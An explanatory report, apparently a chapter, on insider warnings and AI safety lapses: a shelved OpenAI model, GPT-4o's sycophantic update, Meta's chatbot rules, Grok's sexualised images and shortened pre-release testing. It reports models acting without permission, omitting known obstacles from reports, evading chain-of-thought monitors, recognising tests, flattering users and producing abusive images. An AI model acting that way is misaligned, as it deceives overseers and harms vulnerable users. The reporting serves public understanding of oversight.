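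According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model could carry on with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done. Jain said it was hard to strike a balance between stopping too early and going too far. The towns example suggests that this is because scoring a model on finished work favours one that pushes through obstacles, including the need to ask permission.

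The public account of this case comes from one newspaper's reporting and an executive's description of the tests, which did not say how often the problems occurred. Still, the executive spoke on the record, and giving up a planned launch is expensive. OpenAI's own tests found the problems before the public got the model, so internal testing seems to have worked in this case.

It worked for that model, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions of GPT-6. It planned to find the cause of the problems and correct them with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. That might well succeed, but it depends on a score for honesty and restraint that the model can't game, which was Anthropic's difficulty with the disclaimers.

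In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. According to system card passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

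Thezvi argues that unchanged scores indicate a decline, since tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. He suspects this affected some of the biology tests, in which one outside evaluator found large improvements and others found little or none. Differences in method could explain the evaluators' different results just as well.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model was safe. The promise, as The Stack quotes it, doesn't specify a number for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra comes to it. The comparisons that thezvi quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra reports its work more honestly than the model OpenAI shelved.

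## Harm to users that staff saw or predicted

Staff have also reported products that hurt members of the public, either chatbot users or people in photographs that someone asked a chatbot to alter. Some reports concern model behaviour that nobody at the company intended, others concern behaviour that a written company rule allows, and others concern a company's decision to go ahead with a product that its own staff think unsafe. Better tests can catch unintended behaviour. But a chatbot that follows a bad rule will pass any test of whether it follows the rules, and no test helps if executives have already heard the objection and gone ahead.

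### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it. When one jokingly asked about opening a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Developers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's sycophancy also included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

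The cause was how OpenAI scores answers during reinforcement learning. It assigns weights to several reward signals, each of which measures a different quality, such as correctness, safety or helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes in the update, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

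Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal makes up 90 per cent of the total and user ratings the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 5.4. Now suppose engineers propose three changes, each moving ten percentage points from the main signal to user ratings. With any one change, the honest answer still scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. With all three, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI likewise found that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

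### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally produced good results. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that one candidate, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, their New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff.

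The A/B test was badly suited to finding this flaw because it measured what users liked, and giving too much weight to what users liked had distorted the training. A separate test for sycophancy could have caught the flaw. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process did not test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its praise. OpenAI's post and the employees' accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the model slightly off but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts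 could be true if the discussion was never recorded in the formal test results. Still, the executives' decision to overrule the team is less forgivable if the team had named the problem than if it had expressed only a vague unease, and the messages in that channel would show which happened.

OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It launched the model because users who had tried it liked it, and now says this was "the wrong call". The admission is damaging to OpenAI and the employees' account agrees with it on the main point, so the claim that OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts is about as well supported as any in this field.

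### A rollback to another flattering version

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It promised to block future launches over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a test phase with volunteers, and announce even minor updates. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that a single default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

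The restored version, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, had a similar problem, though OpenAI described it as more balanced. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to return to an earlier version because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company therefore knowingly kept some flattery in GG, although it had not intended the flattery in HH. Users did not get a new default model until August, when GPT-5 proved less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

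The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. The HH update was available for only a few days, so it can account for only a small part of this harm. GG and long conversations are more likely contributors. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

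The 50 cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis and how often it is only in use during one. Reporters looked for people who had been harmed, and some of those people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI's figures don't separate the two either. After releasing GPT-5, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people. A further 0.15 per cent, about 1.2 million on the same basis, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Altman said that a very small percentage of users were in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

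By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. In October, a team at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

### Who had seen it coming

Some OpenAI staff had worried about this kind of harm since before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, an app called Replika used OpenAI's language model to provide artificial companions, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Staff argued over Replika in memos and on Slack. Some thought supplying the app was too risky, while others thought adults should be free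 to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She gave her name, and the dispute left written records. Unlike most forecasts by insiders, her warning was also about a specific cause and a specific group of people, so it could be checked against later events. Those events largely confirmed it, although she could not have known which model would cause the trouble or how many people it would affect.

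In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month of daily use. A new, more human-sounding voice did not make people more attached, though the researchers had suspected it would. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Perhaps heavy use made people lonelier, or lonely people used it more. Either way, a product team that treated users' daily return as a sign of success had reason to be careful with that measure.

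In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began to receive strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the team that searched conversations for abuse focused on fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company wasn't yet looking for signs of distress. The warnings came a month before HH, but the company had no way to measure how common the problem was.

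### Meta's written rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set rules for the company's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The report was reprinted as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to comment on a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false statements about real people, if a disclaimer came with them, and arguments that demeaned people because of their race.

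Staff and contractors used the document to decide which behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. A reviewer who followed it would have approved a romantic reply to a child, and nothing in that process would have taught the model to stop giving such replies. At OpenAI, by contrast, the written principles were sound but the model drifted away from them.

According to the document, Meta's public policy staff, lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and it removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters sent questions. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, which forbid sexual role play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised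 other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

There are reasons to doubt that the passages were an error. The Office of Senator Markey objected in a letter that Meta had used the guidelines internally and changed them only after the press obtained them. The guidelines also allowed one kind of remark about a child but prohibited a slightly stronger one, which suggests that someone had deliberated over the wording. But the chief ethicist, who signed off on the 200 pages, may not have read every example. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and final version by 19 September 2025, and asked who had approved the policies and how long they had applied. Those drafts would be the best evidence of whether anyone had objected.

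The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, so the anonymous employee's document helped to explain that conduct. A rule permitting the conduct would not by itself have shown that it occurred.

Officials soon responded, and AIWI lists a letter from 44 state attorneys general to AI companies, a Senate investigation and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta then updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. Outsiders can check that change more easily than a revised internal document, because anyone can test what a chatbot says to an account registered to a teenager.

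### xAI's choice to allow sexual content

xAI's central decision was to offer sexual content at all. Sexual material about fictional adults may be legal, but allowing it makes illegal material harder to keep out. A model that allows some nudity has to determine whether the person shown is an adult, is real and has consented, often from a single photograph and a few words, whereas a model that refuses all nudity only has to recognise it. Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, said that companies which allow sexual content have to take very strong measures to keep children out of it.

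Workers who reviewed Grok's conversations and images were among the first to report problems with it. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that some of them had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Reporters interviewed more than 30 people, and 12 of them described sexually explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse material, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. AIWI's summary overstates this by saying that more than 30 workers described such requests. Twelve is still a lot of first-hand accounts, but they can't show how common the requests were or how often Grok complied.

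Tangermann adds in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that xAI filed no reports with the national centre for 2024, when the centre received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported such material. The workers spoke in 2025, so the 2024 figure doesn't show whether xAI reported the material they described.

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's later investigation for The Washington Post, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, was broader, drawing on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network that Musk also owns. Until the spring of 2025, xAI had told several teams to skip sexual and disturbing content so that Grok would not learn to produce it. It then asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that their work would expose them to such content, and by the summer one worker heard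 that labelling AI-generated nude images was fine. The Post also obtained instructions for xAI's artificial companions to be jealous, sexual and hard to stop talking to. Musk meanwhile promoted a new measure of how long people spent with the chatbot, "user active seconds".

The documents show that xAI wanted sexual content that would hold people's attention. Fewer sources describe the warnings. Two people told the Post that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people also said that these teams struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. Some warnings may have reached only managers who could do little about them. That would still be a serious failure, but a different one from an executive reading a warning and rejecting it.

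Staff had reason to worry because platforms usually find child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, and a newly generated image has no match there. From the spring of 2025, a worker on the image generator often saw requests to undress people and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. In June, a public post on the subject drew more than 27 million views. xAI still built its image editing tools into X in December, making them available to anyone with an account.

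### The flood of images, and the response

Within weeks, users were asking Grok to undress photographs of real women and children. A New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) estimated that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million probably sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, partly because it also counted men and children. It estimated that about 23,000 of these images appeared to depict children. Not all of the 23,000 would necessarily meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although some later accounts describe them all that way.

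Musk said that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, that it refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixes the fault when somebody manipulates Grok into doing something unexpected. His statement doesn't contradict the estimate, because a sexualised image need not show nudity, but it is harder to reconcile with the account of the worker who saw Grok comply with ordinary requests to undress people. KEYT also quotes Musk and xAI promising to remove illegal content, suspend accounts and work with the police. Neither xAI nor X answered the Post's detailed questions.

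X first restricted the feature on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. X later promised to block revealing images of real people wherever the law forbids them, but the Post found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app. xAI, which had only two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025, also advertised new safety jobs.

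*Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that regulators in at least eight countries had acted by late January. Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, restoring it after X added safeguards. India warned X, which blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, but this did not satisfy officials. Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation to include xAI. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

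AIWI credits the anonymous accounts with much of this, but the British and European investigations began before the Post's article, and the images were a more obvious cause. The insiders may matter more to the outcome of those investigations, because Ofcom and the Commission are both asking whether X assessed the risks before it introduced the feature. If the safety teams' messages exist, they would show what X knew at the time.

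An EU ban on tools that undress people in photographs took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones, since the act should already have helped prevent the Grok scandal.

Courts must decide who is responsible for what Grok makes. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first such case against a user, and xAI was itself facing lawsuits that blamed the company, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. One claim against xAI goes further than anything the insiders told the Post. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that xAI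 feeds Grok's abusive images back into its training.

Two more former staff members have since told The Information that over half of Grok's traffic involved adult content, and that engineers were disturbed to see it make pornography of real people without their consent, according to Herald Business. One of two others who spoke to The Verge claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, according to The Decoder. That broad claim mostly expresses frustration and doesn't describe any particular safeguard. Devin Kim, an engineer, has made allegations that a court can examine. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he alleges he repeatedly complained about safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders.

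### Shane Jones and OpenAI's adult mode

Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, warned in 2024 that the company's image generator could produce violent and harmful content. He first raised this internally, then took it to regulators and the public. AIWI records that Microsoft changed the product and that Jones still worked there in March 2026. His case shows that an employee can criticise a product by name and keep the job, though one case is too little evidence to judge how likely that is.

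At OpenAI, the argument over sexual content came before the launch. In October 2025 Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and would soon let adults have erotic conversations with it. This reversed the position OpenAI had taken after Replika. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

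Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed the company's planned "adult mode". TechSpot, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* reports that OpenAI praised her work and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. There is good evidence that she objected and that she was dismissed, but not that the two were linked.

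Other staff had also opposed the plan, as had members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI. When Altman announced the change, OpenAI had said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users.

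## Safety tests cut short before release

OpenAI released its flattering update partly because its launch process didn't include a test for flattery. Since 2024, staff have also complained that they had too few days to run existing tests. Nearly all of these complaints concern OpenAI, which has admitted that it rushed one launch but denies that its testing has become careless.

### What testers do before a release

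Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Asking the model a few hundred questions is quick, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw the ability out. A more demanding test fine-tunes the model first, training it further on the dangerous subject to see how good it could become. That takes custom datasets, extra training and outside experts, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

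Red teamers try to provoke a model into harmful output. OpenAI wrote in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. When red teamers find a problem, developers change the model, and testers may have to repeat earlier tests in case the change broke something else.

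Outside evaluators also run their own tests. One is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help. At OpenAI, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews all the results and can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leaders make the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

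### The odds of catching a rare failure

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and call that rate p. The chance that n separate conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that testers see at least one dangerous answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That is about 39 per cent for 5,000 conversations and over 99 per cent for 50,000. Testers who stop at 5,000 will therefore probably see nothing wrong.

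A team that can read 1,000 conversations a day needs five working days for the smaller test and ten weeks for the larger one. If the team missed the failure in ChatGPT, the failure would occur 50,000 times a week, assuming that each of the 500 million people who used the product weekly in spring 2025 had one conversation a week.

The formula assumes that testers choose conversations at random, but a tester who suspects where a fault lies can test that area directly. If the model fails in 1 of every 100 conversations about a particular poison, 500 conversations about that poison give a 99 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Software can also hold 50,000 conversations far faster than people can read them, although another program then has to judge the answers. If that program detects only half of the failures, the chance of catching at least one in 50,000 conversations falls only to about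 92 per cent.

Running more test conversations doesn't help if the failure can't happen in the test, for example because it occurs only after hours of conversation or only when the model believes that nobody is testing it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, developers can't put a model in every situation it might be used in, so they rely on more limited tests and observations. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, because people tend to expect better behaviour under test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests had some value.

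OpenAI has also tried to predict a model's behaviour by simulating its launch. AI Brief (2026), an unsigned news digest, reports that these predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5 in a study of about 1.3 million conversations. If OpenAI predicted 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, the true number would be between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time, which is useful for failures OpenAI already knows how to count.

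### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after roughly six months of internal use and safety testing, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. Insiders have used that period as a benchmark for later launches.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Two months later, in a Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the launch said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the framework's tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

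A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed to the Post that the team had run the tests in one week. He said this was long enough to complete them but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". In the weeks before, the team had held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

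He had also agreed a fallback plan in April with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This makes the party seem less reckless, because OpenAI could have celebrated the launch of either version. But the plan depended on somebody recognising an alarming result, and the group interpreting the results was short of time.

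OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that safety tests delayed the model's voice feature until the autumn.

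OpenAI and the insiders agree that the tests for catastrophic risk took a week, so that part of the report is well supported. However, outside red teamers had worked with various snapshots of the model for several months. Many of the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were dismayed mainly by how the company treated its new procedure. They had reason to worry about the precedent, since a future model might not be as safe.

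William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark is evidence about earlier launches.

### Months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter. They said testing had become shorter and less thorough, and blamed the company's wish to keep pace with its rivals.

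Some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week to test it before its planned release. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person who knew the testing well as calling the haste "reckless". Another source said that GPT-4's testers had discovered dangerous capabilities only two months into their work.

Testers who know about a danger can look for it in the next model on the first day, so the example doesn't show that every model needs two months of testing. This weakens the case against OpenAI, but o3 was more capable than GPT-4 and might have had new dangers that no existing test covered.

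The Financial Times also reported a separate complaint that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models, despite its commitment to fine-tune models to see how dangerous they could become. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task but none for a fine-tuned version of any newer model. Days after the article, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, said he was broadly happy with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had abandoned an earlier promise to test fine-tuned models. His criticism appears in Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist.

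A former technical employee also objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints and then training them further. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released. That may well have been true of o3, and the report gave no example of a dangerous difference. But two weeks later, a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users showed that a few modest changes in training could noticeably alter a model's behaviour.

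Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company attributed the shorter testing periods mainly to automation. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's practices were "really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". As with GPT-4o, the company defended the quality of the tests more than their length.

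That same week OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Google had not yet published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro either. The companies may still have tested these models, but outsiders can't judge the tests without a report.

### Testing periods by model

Figures for later models are harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues write that GPT-5 had just three weeks of safety testing by contractors, but they add in a footnote that this was only the time METR had with the model before its release, and that OpenAI may have tested it for longer internally.

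Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, exactly six weeks before the company announced it. The known dates for GPT-6 Astra are 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and 3 September, when it was released. The August date comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

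| Model | Release | Time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | Internal use and safety testing |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risk under the new safety framework |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Testing time for some staff and outside groups |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks | METR's access before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Six weeks | Internal availability before the announcement |
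| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 27 days | From OpenAI's finding about cyber capabilities to release |

These periods measure different things, so they can't establish a steady decline. The six months, for example, covers everything OpenAI did with GPT-4, while the one week covers only one part of what it did with GPT-4o. Delaney and colleagues believe the period of internal use before release has become shorter, but note that its exact length is often unknown.

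Anthropic disclosed lapses of its own when it revised its safety framework in October 2024. It said it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations may have lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The possible lack of these techniques is more worrying than the short delay, because testing without them could make a dangerous model look harmless even if testers had plenty of time.

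### Whether a shorter test is a worse one

OpenAI justifies faster testing by saying that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If a new model differs little from the last one, much of the earlier testing still applies. The 2025 framework therefore relies on a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with releases. Experts also run slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

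This is a good answer to anyone who judges testing only by how many days it takes. Reading 50,000 conversations by hand would be a poor use of ten weeks if a program could judge them nearly as well. However, automation does less to speed up work by human experts, or the cycle of fixing a model and testing it again. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI had not fine-tuned its newer models, because that test was missing, not sped up.

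Automated tests also find only the problems they were designed to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that none of the existing pre-release tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring that follows a whole task. It later restored limited access.

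Running the old tests for twice as long would probably not have revealed these problems, which people found by watching the model do real work. Cutting a few days from an automated test may therefore do little harm, but giving people less time to explore a model freely could do much more. The Financial Times' sources said that testers had lost both time and resources, which suggests that the cuts went beyond routine checks. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish which tests it ran on each model, which checkpoint it used and how hard testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities.

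### What outside evaluators may see

Outside evaluators could check such records if given access. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the outside assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and discuss the work with the researchers responsible. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Both the access and the time are a clear improvement on what METR had with GPT-5, which it tested for three weeks.

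The assessors still have far less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these restrictions.

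The assignments are narrow too. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, but it had proposed a broader survey and also asked to analyse internal incidents. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. thezvi, who reports these details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check could settle a dispute like the one over o3.

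Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said that in his last week he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support his claim that the access fell short of Altman's promise.

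OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

### Testing before internal use

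Delaney and colleagues point out that keeping a model inside the company for longer gives testers more time but also prolongs the model's access to company systems, which can include training infrastructure and security controls. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

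Since at least 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capabilities is deployed. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A High rating should also trigger safeguards against misbehaviour when staff use a model heavily for research. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put these in place, and others had made a similar accusation in February. These expert judgements are weaker evidence than a record of which safeguards were running.

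California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover internal use. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from such use, review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and report on the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for a developer's plan. A company that promises only weak tests could therefore comply by carrying them out. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

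In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring more evidence before training models. It paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In the meantime it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Smaller runs are cheaper and easier to stop, but they can't rule out behaviour that appears only at full scale.

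The company then published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, a long-term aim. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes one proposal to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

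OpenAI's policy document of 18 November filled that gap. According to OpenAI, a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that these reviews can stop a launch. But the document says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear whether the group sees every one. In 2024 the group did receive the results for GPT-4o, but it had little time to read them.

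## Approval steps skipped, warnings overruled and boards not told

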